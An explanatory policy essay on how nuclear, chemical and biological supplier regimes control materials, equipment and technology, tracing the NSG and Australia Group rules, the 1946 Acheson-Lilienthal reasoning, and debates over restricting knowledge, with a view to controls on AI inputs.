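# Controlling Materials and Equipment Rather Than Knowledge: The Nonproliferation Regimes and the Question for AI

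## What the supplier regimes control, and how their rules treat knowledge

States try to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with treaties, inspections and export controls. Export controls legally require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods or information abroad. One country's controls achieve little if a supplier in another country will fill the same order, so exporting states coordinate their rules in informal groups called supplier regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group (AG) covers chemical and biological ones. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

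A weapons programme needs materials and equipment, and people who know how to use them. The regimes regulate the materials and equipment in great detail. They regulate knowledge more loosely and exempt whatever is already public. Governments again face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They can control physical inputs, such as the chips on which developers train AI models or the synthetic DNA that someone making a biological weapon might order, or they can try to limit the knowledge the models contain. The nuclear regimes have dealt with a version of this choice for half a century.

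### The treaty clause and the Zangger Committee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III.2, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also restricts exports to these states for peaceful purposes. Parties may not provide them with uranium, thorium or plutonium, or with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissionable material, such as a reactor or a uranium enrichment plant. These exports are allowed only if safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved.

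The clause does not mention information. In May 2026 an Argentine ambassador, speaking for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at the treaty's review conference, said that Article III.2 does not cover exports of technology, such as the design information for a reactor, or of dual-use goods (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). Read on its own, the clause therefore requires safeguards when an exporter sells a plant but not when it sells only the blueprints.

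The treaty also left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They wanted to agree on what the phrase meant and on terms of sale that would let them honour the clause without undercutting one another. The Zangger Committee decided that it would be an informal body and that its decisions would not be legally binding. Each member declared to the others that it would write the shared "understandings" into its own export rules, and the IAEA published them in September 1974.

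The understandings set three conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the material to nuclear explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and must pass both conditions on if it re-exports the goods. Because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards, the committee's list is known as the trigger list. Members have lengthened it as the industry changed. They added detail on gas centrifuges in 1984 and on reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel) in 1985, greatly expanded the enrichment section in 1994, and added uranium conversion plants in 2000. The latest version, from November 2025, clarifies that heavy water, which some reactors need, is controlled only when the buyer wants it for a reactor. The committee now has 39 members. According to a comparison by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the committee's list covers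 material and equipment, while the group's own list also covers technology.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its two lists

In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. Exporting governments took this as proof that buyers could misuse nuclear technology obtained for peaceful purposes. Seven of them (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in London in 1975, and more joined over the next three years, including states that were not parties to the treaty. This "London Club" became the NSG. In January 1978 fifteen governments wrote to the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). The guidelines adopted the Zangger trigger list and added rules on technology.

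That text, much revised, is now Part 1 of the guidelines. It governs goods made for nuclear use: nuclear material, reactors and the special materials that go into them, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, uranium conversion and heavy-water production. Before such an export, the supplier's government obtains a formal promise from the buyer's government that rules out any use in a nuclear explosive. Since 1992, the buyer has also needed an agreement that puts all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, including those unrelated to the purchase. Under a 1994 principle, a government should refuse even a buyer that meets every formal condition, unless it is satisfied that the sale will not help spread nuclear weapons.

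Part 2, the dual-use guidelines, dates from 1992. Members wrote it after learning that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought unlisted dual-use goods to build items on the trigger list. The Part 2 list has six chapters, ranging from industrial equipment and materials to test equipment and components for explosive devices.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes a different test for each of its two lists in its published answers to common questions. For the trigger list, members ask whether the item fits the treaty's phrase, "especially designed or prepared". For the dual-use list, they ask whether proliferators have sought the item, whether governments can control it, and whether control would be feasible and useful. They also consider the number of possible suppliers and the size of the civilian market, so an item can matter a great deal to a weapons programme and still stay off the list. An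 ordinary lathe would probably fail the test, because too many firms make lathes and too many legitimate customers buy them. Most knowledge would also have difficulty passing if members applied the test to knowledge by itself. In practice they never have to, because the lists cover technology only when it relates to an item that is already listed.

Part 2 depends heavily on checks on the buyer. The IAEA circulates the guidelines as letters from the government that chairs the NSG, so the 2019 text is titled *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). Under that text, a licensing officer should consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement or of diverting earlier purchases. Before granting a licence, the government should obtain the end-user's statement of what the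 goods are for and where they will be, and an assurance that neither the goods nor "any replica thereof" will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or a fuel-cycle plant outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country.

Because any list has gaps, the NSG adopted a catch-all control in 2004, under which national law should also require a licence for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. A licensing officer can apply the list knowing only what the item is, but the catch-all applies only if someone knows or suspects what the buyer wants it for. On paper, the catch-all covers much more than the lists, but its effectiveness depends on what exporters and governments know about their customers.

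Forty-eight governments take part in the NSG. They decide by consensus, maintain no formal secretariat, and follow guidelines that have no legal force of their own. Each government licenses exports under its own law, and the group does not approve or block sales. Members mostly share information, above all notices of refusal. A government inclined to approve a dual-use sale that another member has refused is expected to consult that member first.

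Members agree changes to the lists at a yearly plenary, and the IAEA publishes a consolidated text every three years. The newest versions, Revision 15 of Part 1 and Revision 13 of Part 2, appeared on 21 April 2026 and include the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 plenary reaffirmed the guidelines and lists. The only change from that plenary listed in the group's slides is an adjustment to the entry for turboexpanders, machines relevant to heavy-water production. Neither the slides nor the chair's statement of May 2026 includes a change to the definition of technology, so the rest of this section relies on the detailed texts of 2016 and 2019 for that definition.

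### The Australia Group's five lists

The AG began with chemicals. During the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, United Nations investigations into reports of chemical weapons use revealed that the precursors (the chemicals used to make the agent), equipment and other materials had come from several western countries. Fifteen states formed the group in 1985. Its members added biological weapons in 1991 and later extended the controls to manufacturing equipment and its related technology and software (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Today 42 states and the European Union take part. Australia permanently chairs the group and runs its small secretariat. Russia is a member of the NSG but not of the AG.

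The Australia Group keeps five control lists. They cover chemical weapons precursors, civilian chemical plants and equipment that could also be used to make weapons, dual-use biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also cover related software and technology.

The rules around the lists resemble the NSG's. The guidelines include factors for judging a licence application, a catch-all control for unlisted items, and a "no undercut" policy. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the decisions through its own law. The stated aim, though, is to control "tangible and intangible transfers" that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. An intangible transfer passes on controlled technology without shipping an object, for example by emailing a file, teaching a technique or giving advice over the telephone.

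Brockmann doubts that the group has done enough with that half of its aim. He finds no major reform in the past ten years, despite the spread of biotechnology research and industry, and he wants members to explain the limits of list-based controls openly. For intangible transfers, he recommends more use of controls that do not depend on lists, along with outreach and guidance. This suits the problem, because a customs officer can check a crate against a list but does not see knowledge passed on in conversation.

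The group's recent public statements concern continuity more than reform. At the plenary in Sydney from 14 to 18 July 2025, participants marked the group's fortieth anniversary and reflected on the importance of countering chemical and biological weapons (Australia Group, 2025). The group's anniversary statement names India, which joined in 2018, as the newest member and welcomes Albania for unilaterally undertaking to follow the group's rules (Australia Group, 2025). After members met again in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) reported that they had reaffirmed their commitment and that each keeps sovereign control over its licensing. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) noted that members also discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies.

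### How the definition of technology widened

The NSG's rules covered knowledge from the start, but only narrowly. The 1978 text defined technology as "technical data in physical form", which a government could treat much like goods because papers and microfilm are sent as objects. The supplying country designated which data were important enough to count. The data also had to concern plants for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, which produce weapon-usable material or help to produce it. Publicly available data, such as those in published books and periodicals, were excluded.

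The later definition drops most of those limits. It appears in the same words in the 2016 text of Part 1 (IAEA, *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*, 2016) and the 2019 text of Part 2.

| | 1978 guidelines | 2016 and 2019 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the knowledge | Technical data in physical form | Technical data, or technical assistance |
| Subject | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants and their major critical components | Any item on the list |
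| What makes it count | The supplying country designates it as important | It is specific information required for the development, production or use of the item |
| Exempt | Data available to the public | Information in the public domain; basic scientific research |

"Technical data" still means documents such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals. "Technical assistance" is new and includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services, so the definition now covers knowledge that people share directly and may never write down. The three terms in the third row are broad. "Development" begins with design concepts, "production" ends with quality assurance, and "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair.

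The definition covers only information that is *specific* and *required* for a listed item. This excludes general competence in metallurgy or chemistry, however useful to a weapons programme. Even after the expansion, the regime lists only dangerous goods, and it controls knowledge to the extent that the knowledge is tied to one of them. The dual-use list is laid out accordingly, with each of its six chapters listing equipment first, then materials and software, and ending with an entry for the related technology.

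On paper, the guidelines hold this knowledge to the same standard as goods. Technology directly associated with a listed item will receive "as great a degree of scrutiny and control as will the item itself", but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". All of the guidelines depend on national law, since they have no other legal force. It is still telling that the drafters stated this limit in the clauses on technology and software but not in the entries for reactors or machine tools.

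The letters of 1978 suggest why. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each sent the IAEA a second note on the same day as the first. In nearly identical terms, they said they could not yet fully implement the principles for technology transfer "because of the lack of appropriate laws and regulations", but intended to do so once such laws were in force. No government reported the same difficulty with material and equipment. These three of the fifteen states were industrial countries with working customs services and export rules, but they had no settled legal basis for stopping a set of drawings. The later qualification addresses exactly the problem they raised, though this does not prove that it descends from their letters.

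The rule exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Information is in the public domain once somebody has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a journal article or a textbook on sale qualifies. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work that people undertake mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The first exemption depends on whether the information is already publicly available and the second on why people did the work, regardless of how dangerous the information is. Under Part 2, a further exemption covers software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that the buyer can install without much help from the supplier.

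Outside the definitions, the group relies on persuasion. It offers governments a good-practice document on intangible transfers of technology, and at its 2023 plenary in Buenos Aires, members compared how they raise awareness among companies and academic research institutions.

### Controlling plants in order to control know-how

Because nobody can inspect what an engineer remembers, the guidelines apply controls to buildings in the most sensitive cases.

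The first device dates from 1978. A government that received an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or a major critical component or the technology for one, had to accept IAEA safeguards on the transferred plant and on any plant "of the same type" that it built during an agreed period. The annex set that period at 20 years or more and defined type by process, so all gas centrifuge plants were of the same type. Any plant of the same type built during the period fell under a "conclusive presumption" that it used the transferred technology.

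Suppose that state A sells state B a centrifuge plant, which starts up in 1980, and that B opens a second centrifuge plant in 1990. B says its own engineers designed the second plant from scratch. The second plant still comes under safeguards, because the presumption is conclusive and admits no evidence to the contrary. If A had sold only the drawings, the result would be the same, except that the 20 years would run from the start-up of the first plant B built after receiving them. The presumption would not apply if B's 1990 plant used a different process. If B opened another centrifuge plant in 2005, A could still argue that it used the transferred technology, but would have to make the case. Safeguards already in place would continue after the 20 years ended.

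Under the presumption, an inspector needs to know only which process a plant uses and when it started, and does not have to trace an idea from a supplier's drawing office to a plant built ten years later. No one could have settled who had learned what from whom. The presumption did not stop the know-how from spreading, since B could build as many centrifuge plants as it liked if it accepted inspection. It also worked only if someone knew that the second plant existed. When the NSG began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities in 1992, the origin of the know-how mattered much less, because every declared plant came under inspection, whoever had designed it.

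The second device is meant to prevent copying. Under paragraph 7 of the 2016 text, suppliers of enrichment plants that use an established technology should avoid, as far as practicable, handing over the "enabling design and manufacturing technology". An established technology is one that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Suppliers should also seek the buyer's agreement to take the plant or equipment under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". Specialists call this a black-box transfer. The buyer owns the plant and can run it, but the seller doesn't pass on the knowledge of how to make its machines. The supplier should share only the information that regulators and operators need to license the plant and run it safely.

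To qualify, a buyer must be a party to the NPT in full compliance with the treaty, adhere to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), have an agreement with the supplier's government on peaceful use, and meet international standards of security and safety. Suppliers should also encourage the buyer to accept a plant in which the supplier or several countries take part, as an alternative to a purely national one. The rule on copying has exceptions for partners in a joint enrichment company, who may share enabling technology among themselves, and for developers of a new process, who may work together on it until they deploy a prototype. Members review these arrangements every five years, and in 2024 the NSG concluded that the paragraph on new processes needed no change.

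The wording is soft throughout ("as far as practicable", "seek"), and it rests on the assumption that people can learn to run a plant without learning to build one. The dual-use guidelines make a milder version of this distinction between operating and making. A licence for a listed item also authorises the export, to the same user, of the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it, but exporting the knowledge of how to make the item requires a separate decision.

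### One machine, taken through the rules

Suppose a factory in a non-nuclear-weapon state wants to buy a precision machine tool, a computer-controlled machine for cutting metal, from a firm in an NSG country, and the machine is on the dual-use list. The list covers new and second-hand machine tools that exceed certain levels of accuracy or have certain kinds of coordinated movement, but it excludes some that can make only particular parts, such as gears or crankshafts.

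The machine itself needs a licence. The government asks the factory to state how and where it will use the machine, obtains the assurance on nuclear explosives and replicas, considers the factory's record, and checks for refusal notices from other members. If the machine did not meet the list's description, the firm would not need a licence under the list, but the catch-all would still apply if the factory were, or might be, buying it for a nuclear explosive activity.

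The machine's licence also covers an operating manual and a maintenance diagram, because they are the minimum that the user needs. The drawings from which the firm manufactures the machine are technology for "production", and the firm needs separate permission to send them. The definition depends on the content of the data, so in principle it applies equally to drawings sent on paper, on a disk or as an attachment. The qualification about national legislation matters here, however, because a country's licensing law may not cover the attachment.

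An engineer who travels to install the machine and train its operators gives technical assistance, which the licence again covers as long as she keeps to installation, operation, maintenance and repair. If the factory's managers ask her over dinner how to build such a machine themselves, and she answers in specific terms, she passes on production technology, and the written rules treat her answer the same way as the manufacturing drawings. The two are very different for an enforcement officer, because her answer leaves no shipping record and quite possibly no record at all.

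Suppose one of the factory's employees enrols in a mechanical engineering degree in the supplier's country. The guidelines contain no exemption for universities as such. A course on the principles of machining falls outside the controls both because it draws on textbooks that anyone can buy and because it does not teach specific information required for a listed machine. A course in which the machine's designers teach from unpublished manufacturing data would count as training, which the guidelines list as a form of technical assistance. Most teaching is closer to the first course. Postgraduate work in an industrial laboratory may be closer to the second, and the basic-research exemption will help only if the work has no specific practical aim. The university has to judge whether the controls apply, often without anyone on its staff who knows the list.

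The last example is a paper in an engineering journal that describes how to reach the machine's accuracy. Once the journal has published it without restrictions on further dissemination, the information is in the public domain and the regime no longer controls it, even if some of the same details appear in the firm's restricted drawings. The exemption covers information that somebody has already made available, and does not settle whether the author needed permission to publish. National law decides that, and governments that have prosecuted scientists or required licences for research have handled it in different ways.

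## Why the founders chose materials: the argument and its conditions

Before any supplier regime existed, the United States tried to contain the atomic bomb through secrecy. Its nuclear scientists adopted a policy of secrecy well before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu 1972). They began censoring themselves voluntarily around 1940. The government then took over and continued the secrecy after the war.

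In August 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, which explained the basic science of the bomb and left out what officials thought sensitive. Many Americans nevertheless believed that there was a single "secret" of the bomb, which the country could keep if it was careful. Wu cites polls in which any question that mentioned "bomb secrets" drew less support for international control. Members of Congress repeatedly got the president to promise that he would release no atomic information before adequate safeguards existed, and early in 1946 a Canadian spy case involving the Soviet Union hardened opinion against sharing information. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act later that year. According to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, from then until a new act in 1954 the United States developed nuclear technology and refused to transfer any of it.

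The value of this policy depended on how long other countries would take to build a bomb without American help. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, guessed that the Soviet Union would take about 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research, guessed three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Nobody knows how much spying sped this up. Wu quotes the physicist Herbert York, who at first gave espionage most of the credit but later was less sure, because a feat is always easier to repeat once people know that it can be done, as they did after Hiroshima.

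### The report of March 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for United Nations talks on atomic energy. The committee gave the analysis to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, started from the premise that secrecy was not an adequate defence. Competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics, and the industry that could make a bomb was the same one that countries wanted for ordinary prosperity.

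The consultants unanimously decided against relying on a treaty alone, though they had begun with the idea that nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so an inspector at a mine or a reactor would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people, including scientists and probably students, as well as instruments. They would also have to know as much as the plant's operators, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job, and compared it to serving in a Prohibition squad.

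In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants chose to control uranium because it was easier to watch than intentions. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, the self-continuing splitting of atoms on which both bombs and reactors depend, so the problem had "definable boundaries". They wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Thorium cannot start a chain reaction by itself, but someone who already had a fair amount of uranium could use it to make explosive material, so the consultants wanted to control it too, as a margin for error. Rich deposits of both metals occur only under special conditions, which limited the area to survey. The consultants claimed that the scheme would hold for "the next decade or two", and expected to add other materials if physics required it.

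They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the dangerous plants, and leave everything else to nations and companies. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would then be a warning in itself, and nobody would have to wait for evidence that its owner would misuse the ore. By contrast, if any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, a mine alone would not be a sign of misuse.

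The consultants treated knowledge differently. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they wrote that any effort "to confine the inquiring human mind" is "doomed to failure" and ends in "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". They presented this as a lesson of history but cited no particular case, so it rests only on their experience. They also saw a practical use for curiosity, because an authority that did its own research could recruit people who would never join a police force, and it would learn of new ways to cheat as early as anyone.

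*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives a better argument in a less quoted passage. The consultants wrote that the American monopoly rested on two different things, knowledge and physical facilities. Stockpiles, plants and teams of skilled workers take years to move or duplicate, so negotiators can schedule their transfer, but theoretical knowledge passes by word of mouth or in a written formula. The consultants thought that giving a rival all of this knowledge might save it a year or so, or no time at all, and would still leave it many years of work. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead because of "material things", and its lead would depend less and less on other people's ignorance.

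Even so, the consultants did not want to publish everything. Their list of dangerous activities, which nations would have to give up to the authority, includes research on atomic explosives alongside mining, enrichment and plutonium production. They wanted to release secret information in stages, as the authority took on each new task, with the construction of weapons last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage of disclosure might save as much as a year for a nation that already had the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb within five years. Seven scientists, among them the wartime heads of the major laboratories, had sorted the project's secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually and those to hold back until effective international control existed. Basic science filled most of the first two classes, and information on making weapons and designing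 production plants filled the third. When the consultants compared their needs with this classification, they found that they had to disclose only part of the first two classes at the start. So the famous sentence about the inquiring mind defends research into nature, and the consultants were content to keep bomb drawings secret for years.

### Peaceful technology as part of the bargain

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have required the Soviet Union to let in foreigners with real authority and to stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet bomb test.

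President Eisenhower reversed American policy in 1953, when he offered in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share nuclear materials and technology and proposed the body that became the IAEA. Acton describes this as a switch from "develop and deny" to "develop and disseminate", under which a country sells its technology on conditions, such as inspection, meant to keep the buyer from using it for weapons. He thinks Cold War strategy explains the change much better than any reassessment of the 1946 analysis.

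The NPT turned the offer into an obligation. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, Article IV promised the states without them "the fullest possible exchange" of materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful use. Training foreign engineers became part of what the advanced countries gave in exchange for the treaty. A general restriction on nuclear knowledge would have broken that promise, which is probably one reason the regimes defined controlled technology narrowly and exempted whatever was public.

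The system that emerged still controls materials, as the consultants proposed, but without the ownership that was supposed to make that control work. Under the treaty, a state may mine uranium and even enrich it, provided that it declares the material and lets inspectors in. Possession alone is no longer a warning, so inspectors must again check whether lawful work has an unlawful purpose, which the consultants thought hopeless. In Acton's view, the consultants asked only whether inspectors could prevent cheating and overlooked whether the risk of exposure might deter it. He compares safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a lock. The record partly supports him. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994 and Iran in 2005, before either had built a weapon, but it missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, after a war.

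Alongside the international rules, governments went on classifying the information they considered most sensitive. The black-box sales described earlier depend on this secrecy. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, supplied centrifuges on such terms for enrichment plants in the United States and France. When American regulators licensed a laser enrichment plant in 2012, the only part of nonproliferation they examined was the company's handling of classified information, because they held that their responsibility went no further.

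National secrecy also failed to keep centrifuge technology from spreading. Acton counts Iran, Pakistan and North Korea among the countries whose centrifuges derive from technology taken illicitly from Urenco. The trouble these countries took to steal the information shows that it was worth guarding.

### Six conditions for a controllable input

The consultants' case for controlling uranium rests on six features, some stated and some assumed. Weapons require it, nothing else can replace it, those who hold it can withhold it, inspectors can detect and count it, few suppliers can provide it, and civilian users can bear the burden of the controls.

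Every nuclear weapon needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but controlling uranium is enough only if no one can get such a material without it. Necessity and the absence of a substitute are therefore separate conditions, though they are easy to confuse. Thorium was a partial substitute for uranium in 1946, so the consultants added it to the list of controlled materials. Extending the list works for two materials but would fail for fifty.

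An object is in one place at a time, so a government can withhold uranium by not letting it be shipped. A teacher who shares knowledge still has it and cannot take it back from the student. Once a fact is published, a government can therefore no longer withhold it. A classified drawing falls between the two, because its holder can lock it up but may never learn that someone has copied it.

Inspectors can count nuclear material because, except inside a reactor, processing doesn't change the mass of each isotope (each variety of an element). The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product plus the amount in the waste. Inspectors take periodic inventories, check declared shipments, and ask about any difference. They can offer only statistical confidence, because measurements contain errors and inspectors have to work from samples. Knowledge can't be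 inventoried this way, and copying it leaves the original in place. Even within the nuclear field, work on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon lacks the obvious traces that nuclear material leaves.

The number of suppliers varies with the item. According to Acton's figures from about 2016, seven countries sold power reactors on the world market, and fifteen operated an enrichment plant, a reprocessing plant or both. Seventy-one countries and Taiwan held enough nuclear material for the IAEA to classify their activities as significant, and about 110 countries had some ability to make dual-use components for nuclear facilities. An agreement among the makers of valves and gauges therefore needs far more signatures than one among the sellers of whole plants. This helps explain why the NSG considers how many countries could supply a dual-use item before adding it to its list.

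Controlling materials placed almost no burden on civilian users in 1946, when uranium had few commercial uses. The consultants still tried to limit the burden. They left radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and some kinds of power reactor in national hands, and estimated that about half of any large atomic power industry could be open to competition. The burden is heavier today because most power reactors run on enriched fuel, and enrichment is also one of the two main routes to a weapon. Harris writes in *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of a study by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that countries selling reactors have resisted tighter terms of sale.

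All six features can change with time, so the consultants wanted the authority they proposed to constantly re-examine the line between safe and dangerous activities. They noted that enrichment plants were then huge and power-hungry, but warned that this need not always be true. Acton writes that small centrifuge plants are probably the hardest undeclared facilities for inspectors to find.

### A numerical illustration

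The numbers here are invented, and describe no real programme. Suppose that a weapons programme needs three things: a scarce material, a workable design, and enough skilled people and equipment. Its chance of getting the material is 0.4, and its chance of getting the people and equipment is 0.5. The design is widely published, so the chance of getting that is 0.95. If the three chances are independent, the programme succeeds only when it gets all of them, and its chance of success is the product:

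0.4 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%.

Suppose a supplier regime makes the material much harder to buy, cutting the chance of getting it from 0.4 to 0.1. The chance of success falls to about 5%. Suppose instead that governments restrict the design. The design is already in libraries, so they can only hold back some new details, and the chance of getting it falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The chance of success then falls to 18%.

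Halving any one of the three chances halves the result, so the multiplication itself does not favour controlling materials. The case for materials depends on how much a control can reduce each chance, and a control can hardly reduce the chance of getting information that is already published.

For the same reason, the calculation supports secrecy about unpublished designs. If the design were still secret and the programme had only a 30% chance of getting it, the programme's overall chance of success would be 6%. Publication would raise the chance of getting the design to 95% and more than triple the chance of success. A government can therefore classify its weapon drawings and leave textbooks unrestricted without being inconsistent.

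If a second, uncontrolled material could do the same job, the programme would need only one of the two. If its chance of getting the substitute is 0.3, its chance of getting at least one material is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The table repeats the calculation for a substitute nearly as easy to find as clay, which the programme has a 0.9 chance of getting.

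| Chance of success | No substitute | Substitute hard to get (0.3) | Substitute easy to get (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 19% | 28% | 45% |
| Material control (0.4 to 0.1) | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| Design restriction (0.95 to 0.90) | 18% | 26% | 42% |

If the material has no substitute, controlling it removes three quarters of the risk. With a hard substitute, the control removes about a third. With an easy one, it removes slightly less than the weak restriction on the design does, while still requiring licences and inspections and annoying customers. Anyone proposing to control a material therefore has to find out first what could replace it. Even then, the control may lose most of its value if somebody discovers a new substitute, though the rules remain in force.

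The model leaves out two things. First, the chances are unlikely to be independent. A state rich and determined enough to get the material probably has the people too, so the real chance of getting all three would be higher than the product. Second, programmes try again. If this one made a fresh, independent attempt each year, a 19% annual chance of success would add up to about 88% over ten years, and the 4.75% chance left by the material control would add up to about 39%. On that reading, the control mostly delays the programme, and a government may use that time for diplomacy or waste it.

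### Where the conditions weaken

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences study compares how governments try to constrain dual-use technologies, using nuclear controls as the model and examining biology and information technology alongside them. Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, biology as harder and information technology as the hardest. Her findings, sorted by the six conditions, are as follows.

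| Condition | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A dangerous pathogen or toxin | A computer |
| No substitute | Few alternative materials | More than 125 listed agents, and synthetic biology adds to them | Almost any computer will do |
| Holders can withhold it | Governments dominate the field | Laboratories in many countries store and use it | People everywhere already have it |
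| Inspectors can detect and count it | Material leaves traces, and the IAEA inspects | No international inspection | No special materials or facilities to look for |
| Few suppliers | Fewer than ten countries sell reactors or enrichment and reprocessing technology | Many items are available worldwide | Suppliers everywhere |
| Bearable civilian cost | Limited civilian uses, mainly energy and research | Medicine, agriculture and research depend on it | Civilian uses without limit |

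Biology most clearly fails the conditions that materials be hard to substitute and easy to count. A weapons programme that cannot get one agent may use another, so the Australia Group needs long lists of pathogens where the nuclear regime needs a handful of materials. Microbes also multiply, so a small undeclared sample can become a large one, and the balance sheet that works for uranium is useless. Harris nevertheless warns that making an agent of weapons quality and spreading it effectively remains much harder than most people believe, even as modified organisms become cheaper to make. If she is right, much of the difficulty comes after a programme has the controlled item, when practical skill matters more than supply.

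Information technology now meets only one of the conditions, necessity, and only in a trivial sense. Harris notes that the small number of computers was at first the main limit on their hostile use. That limit was gone by the time of her study, when some 15 billion devices were connected to the internet. A scarce input can become common within a few decades, which raises the question of whether the chips that train AI models will too.

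The technical conditions explain only part of the ranking. Governments built nuclear technology for war, and its destructive power was plain from the beginning. Cyber weapons had not directly killed anyone when Harris wrote, and she suggests that this is partly why states had done so little to restrain them. Governments also wanted to keep using them. Three technologies are too few to separate the effect of scarce materials from the effect of fear. The comparison does support the more modest claim that governments willing to restrain nuclear technology had many more ways to do it than they had for the other two, because a treaty could act on mines, plants and shipments.

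### The fairness objection

If knowledge helps people build weapons, a treaty might restrict it as well as materials. Alisa Carrigan made a similar case in *Physics Today* in December 2007. According to Shariati's summary in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008), she argued that the spread of knowledge mattered as much as the spread of material, and that scientists from some countries should not train in foreign nuclear facilities, even peaceful ones. Her main example was South Africa, whose scientists trained in the United States and Europe before their country built its own weapons.

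Shariati, a physicist in Tehran, replied that such a rule has no natural stopping point. Chemical and biological weapons are dangerous too, so the rule would have to extend from nuclear physics to much of chemistry, pharmacy and biology, and then to number theory and software, because of their use in codes and hacking. People keep writing down and publishing what they learn by practice, so controls on training would lead to controls on journals, conferences and sabbaticals. He called the result a "Knowledge Nonproliferation Treaty" and said it would create "scientific apartheid" by dividing humanity into those who may know and those who may not, with the first group entitled to police the second.

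He objected that this was unworkable, not that it was wrong. He separated three probabilities: that a nation knows how to make a weapon by a given date, that it has one, and that it uses one. Studying abroad raises the first, but so does the general progress of science, so the first drifts towards certainty whatever the treaty forbids. The other two depend heavily on regional tension. He therefore wanted governments to work on reducing that tension, and feared that a nation shut out of learning would become poorer and more aggressive.

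The argument has two weaknesses. First, as Shariati defines them, all three chances can only rise with time, because a nation that has had a weapon "before 2020" has also had one before 2030. His point about tension makes more sense as a claim about the risk in any given year. Second, he wrote that the nations with enough motivation had all succeeded, but he drew this lesson from a list of nations that did. The list omits Iraq, whose secret programme inspectors uncovered in 1991. These criticisms don't affect his claim that time erodes any control on general knowledge, which matches the consultants' view of 1946.

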